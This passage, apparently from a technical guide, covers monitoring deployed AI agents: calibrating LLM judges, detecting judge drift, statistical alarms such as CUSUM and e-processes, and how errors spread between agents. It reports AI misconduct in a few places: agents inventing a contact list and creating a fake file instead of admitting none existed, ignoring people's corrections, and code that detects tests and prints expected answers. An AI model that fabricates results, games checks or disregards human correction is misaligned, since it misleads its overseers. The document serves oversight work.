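Here $\bar y_{\text{cal}}$ is the human-labeled success rate on the calibration set, and $p_{\text{cal}}$ and $p_{\text{live}}$ are the judge's pass rates on that set and on live tasks. The weight $\lambda$ is smaller when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found a version of this method more efficient than Rogan–Gladen, especially with poor judges.

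For monitoring, though, the age of the labels matters as much as efficiency. The next table applies each method to the judge in the example, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and unlimited judge scores. The last column shows the result if the deployer collects the labels while the success rate is 80% and keeps using them after the rate falls to 70%.

| Method | 95% margin of error at 80% | Estimate after the fall, with old labels |
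|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.5 points | 80% |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±6.4 points | 70% |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points | 76% |

Prediction-powered inference gives the most precise estimate when the labels are fresh, but it misses more than half of the decline when they are old, because it assumes that the calibration set still resembles live traffic. Rogan–Gladen assumes only that $r$ and $f$ have stayed the same. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. A deployer could reasonably use Rogan–Gladen to track the success rate from week to week, and prediction-powered inference whenever new human labels arrive.

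The judge's scores can also help choose which answers people should label. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted answers into ten bins by judge score, labelled about a quarter of each bin, and weighted the human results by bin size. On three sets of human preferences, sampling without these bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 62% higher. With the bins, the best possible linear correction removed only another 1.0% to 5.3% of the error.

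Liu and colleagues also tried giving more labels to the bins where the judge's scores suggested more uncertainty. Across 19 question-answering systems, the effect ranged from halving the error to raising it by 72%. In the worst case, the judge's scores showed almost no uncertainty in the top bin, so the rule cut that bin's labels from 25 to five, although people accepted only 77% of the answers in it. Sampling the same share of every bin is therefore a sensible default. It also helps to use fewer bins when there are few labels. With 100 labels on one dataset, five bins per task type worked better than ten, which left most bins with two labels each.

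A calibration also applies only to the system whose answers were used to compute it. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma ($r - f = 0.09$) than for Qwen ($r - f = 0.38$). Rogan–Gladen with one calibration shared by both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8.

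A deployer that replaces the model inside its agent could make the same mistake by keeping the old calibration. Fiedler recommends reporting $r - f$ for each model, with an interval, and making weaker claims when $r - f$ is low or differs between models. These figures are worth asking for when judging a monitoring system, because no one can work out the success rate from the pass rate alone.

### When the judge changes

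A judge is also a deployed model, so it can drift. To tell a change in the judge from a change in the system, the deployer can combine a pinned judge, a reference set and fresh human labels.

A pinned judge uses a fixed model version, prompt and settings, though pinning a judge has the same limits as pinning the system it grades. Before switching to a new judge version, the deployer should have the old and new versions grade the same week's outputs, so that it can relate the new scores to the old ones.

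The reference set consists of stored outputs that people have already graded, and the current judge regrades them on a schedule. The outputs never change, so only a change in the judge or its surrounding software can shift the results by more than ordinary noise. In the worked example, if the reference set had 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the judge would still pass about 90 of the right ones, but the number of wrong ones it passes would rise from about 20 to 30.

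Fresh human labels are necessary because the reference set becomes outdated. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that an unchanged judge can become less consistent with human graders when the cases it grades change. A judge that grades salary questions well may grade self-employment questions badly, and a reference set of only salary questions will not reveal this.

| Judge's pass rate on live tasks | Judge on the reference set | Success rate from fresh human labels | Likely explanation |
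|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Steady | Falls | The system is worse or the tasks are harder |
| Falls | Stricter | Steady | The judge changed |
| Steady | More lenient | Falls | A lenient judge is hiding a decline |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The judge handles new kinds of task badly |

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tested an automatic version of this comparison on human-rated assistant replies and summaries. In each run, the judge graded a sample from a stream of 1,200 tasks and, after every five tasks, regraded one of 200 reference items. Li changed the judge after task 300. When the live scores triggered an alarm, the monitor attributed it to the judge if the reference scores had already shifted or did so within a set number of tasks. Otherwise, it attributed the alarm to the system.

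When Li replaced the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, the monitor detected the change in all 60 runs on replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Detection typically took about 500 tasks. With only 50 reference items and one regrade every 20 tasks, the monitor detected the change in four of 60 runs. A stricter grading prompt was a harder test because it made the system look worse. The monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on replies, provided it waited up to 300 tasks before attributing it to the system.

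In half of those 120 runs, however, the system had got worse too. Li's rule attributes the problem to the judge whenever both alarms go off close together, because a changed judge makes the live scores unreliable. That verdict doesn't rule out a decline in the system, so the next step is to recalibrate the judge and regrade the recent outputs. Li's method also needs frequent regrading, and the full arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every task.

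Some deployers will want to adjust the judge's prompt as human feedback arrives. Kleinkop and colleagues tried this on streams of 500 turns from online-shopping conversations and found that it could restore the judge's agreement with people after the cases changed. No single method or timetable worked best for both of their judges. They also gave the software a clean human score for every turn, whereas real feedback is sparse, late and noisy. Each new prompt changes the judge, so the deployer should regrade the reference set with the new prompt before adopting it. AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP02 Evaluate and track ongoing agent performance* recommends tagging releases and configuration changes so that engineers can match them to shifts in the scores. Deployers should record changes to the judge in the same log as those tags.

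### When an explanation hides a wrong answer

A judge may pass more wrong answers because the agent has started to explain itself better. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed 14 judges a picture, a question about it and an answer, with or without a supporting explanation. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation, 29.7% of those with a short justification and 28.6% of those with step-by-step reasoning.

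Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also accepted more of the right answers. A deployer that checked only overall agreement with people would barely have noticed the effect. It was largest in the open models, but two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Warning the judges or asking them to solve the question first helped only to a limited extent, and inconsistently.

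This can also raise the share of wrong answers that pass from 20% to 30%, as in the worked example. If an update makes an agent's answers more persuasive, a reference set of its older, terser answers won't reveal the problem. Fresh human labels should, although people can be swayed too. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) collected 3,000 human ratings of answers to common-sense questions and found that model-written explanations shifted the ratings. Reviewers should therefore record a verdict on the answer before they read the agent's reasoning.

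An answer's reasoning can still give a capable judge useful evidence. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade answers to 500 factual questions with and without the reasoning. A small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the answers and got only 23% of them right. The table converts their results into the two rates that matter for calibration.

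| Judge | Right answers passed: answer only | With reasoning | Wrong answers passed: answer only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

Including the reasoning with each answer ruined Qwen3-8B as a judge and made DeepSeek-V3.1 slightly better, with $r - f$ rising from 0.46 to 0.52. It made Claude worse, with $r - f$ falling from 0.62 to 0.48. Claude's agreement with the correct verdict still rose from 76% to 84%, because most of the answers were wrong and that favours a stricter judge. On a system that gets 80% of its answers right, the same rates would reduce agreement from about 87% to 63%. Tu and colleagues did not let the judges reason before giving a verdict, so newer judges that do may handle this better.

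It makes sense to grade the answer and the reasoning separately. When grading the answer, the judge should see the task, the answer and any source documents, but not the agent's argument for it. Grading the reasoning is most useful when the judge can check it against other evidence. For example, if an agent says it ran the tests but the tool log contains no test run, that is a real fault even if the code works. Tu and colleagues caution that flawed reasoning can end in a right answer, and that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to be reliable on the steps that led to it. A judge may also share the agent's blind spots, particularly if both use the same model.

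### When the monitor fails silently

The grading system can break without warning. Bajaj's *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) gives that name to a failure during which every measurement in use looks normal. Of 36 public incidents Bajaj could verify, 53% were silent, meaning they were found only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. Public incidents are not a random sample, so this isn't an estimate of how often failures go unnoticed. Bajaj also cites an experiment by Pandey in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the variety of outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. A tool that suggests headlines would be much less useful after losing that much variety, but its accuracy score would barely change.

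Bajaj distinguishes failures that an extra monitor could catch from those that no available signal could reveal. For example, if an agent copies figures from a database, a program can compare them with the originals, and the deployer only has to install the check. If the deployer has no record of the originals, it first has to start keeping one.

Software faults can also distort the scores. Suppose the judge times out on 10% of tasks and the surrounding code counts a missing verdict as a pass. A pass rate of 69% then becomes 72%, the same figure that the more lenient judge produced. Leaving those tasks out is safer, but the estimate will still be too high if long, difficult tasks time out more often. The deployer should report how many tasks it sampled, graded and failed to grade, and run the reference set through the same software as live tasks. That run would reveal this fault, because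 the share of known wrong answers that pass would rise from 20% to 28%, while testing the judge alone would miss it.

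## Telling a real fall from noise

In January 2026 an independent site called Marginlab was running Claude Code on 50 tasks a day from SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-repair problems. Near the end of the month it reported a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs, down from a baseline of 58%, and called the fall statistically significant. A member of Anthropic's Claude Code team then wrote that the company had introduced a harness fault on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January.

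This looked like a success for outside monitoring, but the arithmetic is less clear. If a system passes a share $p$ of its tasks, the score from $n$ independent runs has a 95% margin of error of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For 50 runs at 58%, the margin of error is 13.7 points. Even with no change, Claude Code would score 50% or less on about one day in six. For 655 runs, the margin shrinks to 3.8 points, so a four-point fall is just statistically significant. But that treats the 58% baseline as exact, and it also came from a limited number of runs. If it came from another 655, the margin on the difference between the two scores is about 5.4 points, and a four-point fall could be chance. One critic pointed out that the site seemed to allow for uncertainty in only one of the two scores.

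Anthropic confirmed a fault, but the tracker's estimate of a four-point fall may still have been mostly noise. The fault lasted two or three days, which covered 100 to 150 of the tracker's runs. To lower the average over 655 runs by four points on its own, it would have had to cause about 26 extra failures, a fall of 17 to 26 points on those days. Anthropic did not say how much harm the fault did.

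Critics also objected that the site ran its tests once a day, so it could not detect a problem that came and went with the time of day. Claude Code changes often, so a lower score might reflect a new version of the program rather than a change in the model. One of the original SWE-bench co-authors suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Marginlab put the cost of its 50 daily tasks at $100 to $150 at normal prices, so the larger test would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day. The co-author also thought that overloaded servers might explain some of the variation. Others replied that overloaded servers affect users too, and worse answers at busy hours are indeed a decline for anyone who works then, unlike random variation between runs.

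A baseline also goes out of date when the model changes. Brown, in *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, gives each model version its own baseline, the median of its first 14 days. Claude Code's was about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7. When the score later dropped to 52%, the fall was 13 points from the new baseline but would have been only two from the Opus 4.6 baseline. Brown sells access to competing models, and the 52% was a single day's score, so the size of that fall is uncertain.

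### Comparing the same tasks before and after

Running the same tasks before and after a suspected change removes much of the noise, because some tasks are simply harder than others and a fresh sample may contain more of them. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend counting only the tasks whose result flips. Suppose a system's score on 300 tasks falls from 80% to 76%:

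| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 219 | 21 |
| Wrong before | 9 | 51 |

Of the 300 tasks, 270 had the same result both times, so only the 30 that flipped are evidence of whether the system got worse. Of those 30, 21 went from right to wrong. If nothing had changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 21 or more going from right to wrong would be 2.1%. A test that compared 80% with 76% without pairing the tasks would give about a 12% chance of a fall at least that large.

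Statisticians call this McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues used it on compressed versions of Llama models, and across about 20,000 questions it detected a fall of only 0.3 points in one of them. It did not flag any of four changes that should have made no difference, such as rerunning the same model or moving it to other chips, although 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers flipped. An alarm based only on how many answers flipped would be less reliable, because two compressed versions had almost the same share of flips (8.7% and 9.0%), but one had lost 0.8 points and the other nothing.

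Only tasks whose results flip add information to the test, so running the others wastes money. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 questions and found 5,604 whose result never changed. Dropping those questions cut the test nearly in half and kept 86% to 89% of the flips that the compressed models produced.

Pairing helps less with agents, because the same agent often succeeds at a task in one run and fails it in another. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the gap. In one pair of runs at that setting, the agent wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. It searched a single file in one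 run and failed, while in the other it searched the whole folder and succeeded.

Their figures give a rough idea of how much pairing reduces noise. One configuration solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Drawing 500 new tasks for each run would have raised that to about 2.1 points. For another configuration, which solved 63.5%, the standard deviation was 1.1 points and would have been about 2.2 with new tasks. Reusing the same tasks therefore cut the noise by roughly a third to a half. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, each version needs nine full runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 runs, or 18,000 agent tasks, to detect a one-point difference.

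*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a tiny p-value from one run of each version describes only those two runs. If a busy server distorted the results of one run, McNemar's test would correctly detect a difference that the new version did not cause. This is another reason to run each version several times, at different hours and on different days.

### The smallest fall that a sample can reveal

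Before choosing how many tasks to run, deployers should know how small a fall they could detect with a given number. A proposition by Şenol gives the smallest detectable fall for an alarm that sounds when the average of the last $n$ results drops below a threshold. Let the success rate be $p_0$ before the fall and $p_1 = p_0 - \delta$ after it, and let $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$ be the standard deviation of a single result.

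1. To keep the chance of a false alarm at $\alpha$, set the threshold at $k = p_0 - z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0/\sqrt{n}$. For a chance of 5%, $z_{1-\alpha}$ is 1.645.
2. After the fall, the average is centred on $p_1$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$. It drops below $k$ with probability $\beta$ or more only if $k$ is at least $z_\beta\,\sigma_1/\sqrt{n}$ above $p_1$. For a detection rate of 80%, $z_\beta$ is 0.842.
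3. Putting the two together gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{z_{1-\alpha}\,\sigma_0 + z_\beta\,\sigma_1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The next table applies the formula to a system that starts at 80%. The last column assumes the deployer checks the average 67 times and divides the 5% among the checks.

| Results in the window | Smallest detectable fall, one check | With 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24 points | 38 points |
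| 120 | 10 points | 15 points |
| 360 | 5 points | 9 points |

Detecting a fall half as large takes about four times as many results. The earlier sample schedule, with 180 results a day and 1,500 a week, could detect a fall of about eight points in a day and just under three points in a week. The formula treats the baseline as exact, but if the baseline comes from only as many results as the window, the smallest detectable fall is about 1.4 times as large as the formula gives. If a judge makes a 10-point fall look like a seven-point one, detecting it takes roughly twice as many results.

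Results from live traffic may also carry less information than the same number of independent results, because tasks from the same customer tend to succeed or fail together. For example, if 100 customers contribute ten results each, and results from the same customer have a correlation of 0.2, the 1,000 results carry as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 360, independent ones. Xie (2026) argues more generally, in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, that a deployed model's results depend on one another because users respond to earlier answers, so a monitor should not treat them as independent.

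### Faults that affect only some users

An overall average is a poor way to detect a fault that badly affects a few people. At the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault in 2025, 16% of one model's requests went to the wrong servers. If the fault lowered the success rate among those requests from 80% to 60%, the overall success rate fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The table shows how many results it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

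| Share of requests affected | Fall in the average | Results needed overall | Results needed within the affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 3.2 points | About 1,000 | 29 |
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | About 390,000 | 29 |

A random sample would need about 180 requests to include 29 from the larger group, so looking at that group separately takes less than a fifth of the data. For the smaller group, it takes less than a hundredth.

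Nobody knows in advance which group to look at. If a deployer splits traffic into 40 groups by region, product and type of task and tests each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, assuming the tests are independent. Dividing the 5% by 40 (the Bonferroni correction) brings that chance back to 5%, but each group then needs 66 results instead of 29. The correction is usually worthwhile unless the groups are so small that 66 results take months to arrive.

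Li simulated a fall in quality confined to one of the six topics in a set of assistant replies. A monitor that pooled all the topics never detected the milder version of the fall at any of three sampling rates, but one that tracked each topic separately, with the Bonferroni correction, could detect it at the same rates.

Grouping results by task type is as useful here as in a fixed test set. In *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested open models at competing hosts and found that one version of Llama 3.3 70B was close to normal on general knowledge but had severe trouble with multi-step reasoning.

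Kübler and colleagues suggest testing both the pooled results and the group with the largest fall relative to its noise. To test that group, the deployer simulates many rounds in which nothing has changed, records the largest fall relative to noise in each, and checks how often it is at least as large as the real one. The pooled test is better at detecting a small loss across all groups, while the largest-fall test is better at detecting a large loss in one group. A deployer who has a specific reason to suspect one group, such as a new release in one region, can test it at the full 5% level without correcting for the other 39, as long as the suspicion arose before they saw the data.

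### Why daily tests produce false alarms

Testing at the 5% level once a day produces a false alarm about every 20 days. Over a month, the chance of at least one is 79%. False alarms are less of a problem when each test adds new data to the old, because successive tests then share most of their results, but they remain a problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies that were checked up to 100 times as data accumulated and stopped at the first significant result. Of these studies, 37.6% found an effect that wasn't there.

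Li tested the common monitoring practice of repeating a significance test on a moving window after every new result. The practice gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant replies and 67% of runs on summaries.

Waiting for several bad days in a row reduces false alarms but is crude. Brown suggests ignoring one bad day and treating a week below the baseline as a signal. But if a healthy system has an even chance of finishing below its baseline on any given day, a run of seven such days will still begin about 1.4 times a year. The rule also doesn't account for how far below the baseline each day falls.

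### Adding up the shortfalls

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of how much worse than expected the results have been. Engineers have used such charts to monitor processes since the 1950s. Suppose a deployer runs 60 tasks a day on a system that normally fails 20% of them, or 12, and wants to know quickly if the failure rate rises to 30%, or 18. The midpoint is 15. If $F_t$ is the number of failures on day $t$, the total is

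$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + F_t - 15).$$

In this example, the system gets worse after day 4 and the alarm threshold is 8. The running total falls by three on an average healthy day and rises by three on an average day after the decline. It can't go below zero, so a run of good days in March does not hide a fall in April.

| Day | Failures out of 60 | Failures minus 15 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
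| 1 | 13 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | +1 | 1 |
| 4 | 12 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 17 | +2 | 2 |
| 6 | 19 | +4 | 6 |
| 7 | 16 | +1 | 7 |
| 8 | 18 | +3 | 10 (alarm) |

A test at about the 5% level would have raised an alarm on day 6, the first day with 18 failures or more. But it would also raise one about every 23 days on a healthy system. The CUSUM's threshold can be raised to make false alarms as rare as the deployer likes:

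| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay, 10-point fall | Average delay, 5-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 109 days | 2.6 days | About 8 days |
| 8 | 341 days | 3.3 days | About 12 days |
| 10 | About 1,050 days | 3.9 days | About 16 days |

These figures assume independent results. A rule that raises an alarm on any day with 22 or more failures would raise a false one about once in 490 days, but it would take an average of 34 days to catch the five-point fall. The CUSUM with a threshold of 8 catches it in about a third of the time because it carries excess failures over from one day to the next.

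The rate of false alarms depends heavily on how accurate the baseline is. If the system's true success rate was 78% all along and the deployer believed it was 80%, false alarms would come roughly every two months instead of once a year. An error of that size is quite possible, since even 1,500 baseline results leave a margin of error of two percentage points either way.

A deployer can measure how often a detector raises false alarms by running it on old results from a period with no known fault. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) describes resetting the detector after each alarm, then dividing the length of the record by the number of alarms to get the average interval between false alarms. The record has to be long. Şenol points out that a detector that raises no alarms on 12 healthy streams could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 22% per stream. It would take 59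 healthy streams without an alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate was below 5%.

### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

A CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm, and its threshold only determines how often. Another family of tests limits the chance of ever raising one. They work like a bet against the claim that the system still gets at least 80% of its tasks right. The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after every wrong answer and by 0.875 after every right one. If the success rate is 80%, the game is fair, since 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. By Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, the stake in a fair game has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20.

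So the deployer can check the stake after every result and raise an alarm when it reaches 20. For a false-alarm chance of $\alpha$, the threshold is $1/\alpha$. Starting from a stake of 1, an ordinary day with 12 failures out of 60 reduces it to 0.21, while a day with 18 failures raises it to 5.4. A second day with 18 failures raises it to 29, which sets off the alarm. Statisticians call each multiplier an e-value and the running product an e-process. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) uses e-processes to monitor whether a deployed model's stated confidence still matches its results.

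With fixed bets, the stake would shrink so much over 30 ordinary days that a 10-point fall would need about another month to win it back. One solution is to start again whenever the stake drops below 1. If we add the logarithms of the multipliers instead of multiplying, and reset the total to zero whenever it becomes negative, we get the standard CUSUM for right-or-wrong results. He and colleagues use this version to detect when a host that had passed their checks gets worse. Resetting speeds up detection but gives up the lifetime guarantee. Li's monitor instead varies the bet based on the results so far and bets nothing while they show no sign of a fall, which preserves both the stake and the guarantee.

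Li compared how well an e-process of this kind and two older methods detect a switch to a slightly more lenient judge. The comparison used the stored, human-graded answers that reveal a change in the judge, with 60 runs for each kind of text.

| Method | False alarms: replies | False alarms: summaries | Change detected: replies | Change detected: summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated significance test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
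| Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The repeated test's detection rates are not very informative because it raised so many false alarms. The Page–Hinkley test needed 60 extra change-free streams to set its threshold and still missed most of the lenient judge's effect. This is one author's comparison on two datasets, so it doesn't prove that e-processes always do better.

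*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* explains that a test which stays valid at every moment, such as one based on e-values, can't be more powerful than the best test designed for one fixed sample size, and in practice is less powerful. E-values therefore suit monitoring with no fixed end, while McNemar's test is the better choice for a deployer who compares two versions once, on 1,500 results.

E-values are convenient when there are many groups to watch. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) notes that the average of several e-values is itself a valid e-value, even if they depend on one another. With 40 groups, the deployer can average the 40 e-values and raise an alarm when the average reaches 20. One group could trigger the alarm alone if its e-value reached 800, or several groups with smaller falls could trigger it together.

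The same mathematics can monitor a single agent while it works. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method in which a second model scores an agent's progress after every step. The stake grows when the scores look more like those of past failures than past successes, and the system can stop the agent once the stake crosses a threshold. E-valuator also offers a lower threshold, fitted to past data, that catches more failures but limits false alarms less strictly.

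### Setting the threshold

There is nothing special about 5%. The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $A$ be the average number of days between false alarms, $D$ the average number of days it takes to detect a decline, and $r$ the number of declines in a year. If a false alarm costs $C_f$ to investigate and an undetected decline costs $C_d$ a day, the yearly cost is

$$\frac{365}{A}\,C_f + r\,D\,C_d.$$

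In this example, a false alarm costs $2,000 in engineers' time, and the system has three 10-point declines a year. At 3,000 tasks a day, each decline causes 300 extra wrong answers a day. The table uses the CUSUM above and compares wrong answers that cost $5 each, as they might in a shopping assistant, with ones that cost $40.

| Alarm threshold | Yearly cost at $5 per wrong answer | Yearly cost at $40 per wrong answer |
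|---|---|---|
| 6 | $18,400 | $100,300 |
| 8 | $17,000 | $120,900 |
| 10 | $18,200 | $141,100 |

At $5 the choice hardly matters, though 8 is slightly better than the rest. At $40 the deployer should pick 6 or lower, accept more false alarms, and run more tests. Going from 60 to 120 tasks a day, at 20 cents a task, would cost about $4,400 more a year and detect each decline roughly a day sooner, which is worth $12,000 each time.

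The tradeoff between false alarms and missed falls varies from system to system, so it's worth measuring on past data. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of models that predict disease, tested several CUSUM thresholds on 48 simulated shifts. Doubling the threshold cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while the number of shifts detected fell only from 41 to 38. The typical delay rose from none to two monitoring periods. Most deployers would accept that tradeoff, but a hospital might not. Engineers who have chased several false alarms will also be slower to respond to the next alarm, an effect that is hard to put in a formula.

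An automatic second test makes the compromise much easier. The deployer sets the CUSUM's threshold low, at 6, and has each alarm start a fresh run of 1,500 tasks, which costs about $300. The software calls an engineer only if that run also shows a fall at the 5% level. False calls then come about once in six years instead of every 109 days, and the second run will almost never miss a real, ongoing fall of five points or more. In the $5 example, the yearly cost drops to about $14,000. The second test must use only new results, since the ones that set off the alarm are bound to look bad.

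## How an upstream error spreads to other agents

Monitoring one agent can show that it is getting more answers wrong, but not how other agents in its chain use those answers.

### One wrong figure

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical manufacturer that plans production with four agents. The forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart in a sales report as 105,000.

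| Agent | What it works from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The sales report | Forecasts demand from the misread figure of 105,000 units |
| Procurement | The forecast | Orders materials for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery |
| Production planning | The forecast and confirmation of the order | Moves workers from other products and books overtime |
| Logistics | The expected production volume | Books a fleet of trucks and warehouse space in three states |

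As in the earlier market-briefing example, the later agents do their jobs correctly. The procurement agent receives the number but not the chart, so it can't compare them. Its job is to work out what materials the forecast requires, and checking the forecast may be assigned to someone else or to no one. A human buyer might remember that the company usually sells about 10,000 units and call the forecasting department. The agent has only its context, and nothing there marks which parts are wrong, just as nothing marks its own earlier mistakes.

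Rewriting then removes any sign of doubt. Suppose the forecast had been "about 105,000 units, although the label was hard to read". The purchase order would still list 105,000, because the order form has no field for uncertainty. The production planner sees both the forecast and the order confirmation, which look like two pieces of evidence even though the confirmation only repeats the forecast's figure.

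Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. While four agents were organising an event, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list. Any agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, and each spent more than eight hours on it before a person ended the search. The agents ran on models from different companies, but this did not prevent the error from spreading.

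### Five kinds of upstream error

A wrong figure is only one of the things an upstream agent can pass on.

| Kind of error | Example | Why the next agent may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | 105,000 units in place of 10,500 | It can't see the source |
| Flawed plan | Delete the old database, then test the new one | Each step looks like an ordinary instruction |
| Lost requirement | A travel request with no departure airport | It fills the gap with the usual value |
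| Changed format | Revenue in thousands where it used to be in dollars | The field still contains a valid number |
| Bad working habit | Code that recognises a test and prints the expected answer | The work passes |

A flawed plan can do a lot of damage because every later step follows it. According to Reid and colleagues, Barrak studied a chain of a planner, an executor and a critic, and found that a flawed initial plan was the best single predictor of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of upstream errors.

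Requirements often disappear when one agent summarises a request for another. In another invented example, a contractor asks a company chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot's summary is accurate but omits the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had filled in a form, the empty fields would have shown the booking agent what to ask.

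A word can also change meaning at a handoff, even when neither agent writes anything false by its own standards. In a hypothetical example from the 2025 report, an agent that manages a power grid describes a substation as "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. An agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal, which overloads the substation.

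Software that expects one format tends to stop with an error when it gets another, as happened in 2023 to deployers who ran GPT-4's code exactly as delivered. A change of units causes no such error, so it is often harder to catch.

### A false notice in six frameworks

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tracked how a single false statement spread through teams of agents built with six popular frameworks (software packages for connecting agents). Each team had three or four agents in roles such as planner, coder and reviewer. The researchers added a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source to one agent's standing instructions. They then measured the share of agents that repeated or relied on the notice, not counting those that mentioned it only to reject it.

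In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up using the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% did. Including a reviewer did not reliably stop the notice from spreading. It spread one agent at a time when the agents worked in sequence, but when they worked through a coordinator, it reached the others as soon as the coordinator adopted it.

These figures are probably close to a worst case, because models learn to follow their standing instructions. In another test, Xie and colleagues put a plainly worded false claim into an ordinary message. The claim almost never reached the team's final output in most settings, but it did in 46.7% of runs with the MetaGPT framework on multi-step maths problems. The earlier figures are therefore most relevant to errors that agents read as instructions, such as an outdated rule in a shared prompt.

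The researchers also modelled the spread mathematically, much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ is using the false claim in round $t$, and $N(i)$ the set of agents whose messages it reads. If $\beta$ is the chance that one such message passes the claim on, and $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops it, then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j\in N(i)}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

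The first term covers agents that keep the claim, and the second covers agents that pick it up from at least one neighbour. To estimate $\beta$ and $\delta$, Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a meaningless codeword and recorded which of the others repeated it over five rounds.

| Arrangement | $\beta$ | $\delta$ | Agents with the codeword at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, with one agent in the centre | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
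| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some messages going back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

Agents almost never dropped the codeword. When every agent read every other agent's messages, a single message had only a 37% chance of passing the codeword on, but an agent that received it from all four neighbours had an 84% chance of adopting it ($1 - 0.63^4$).

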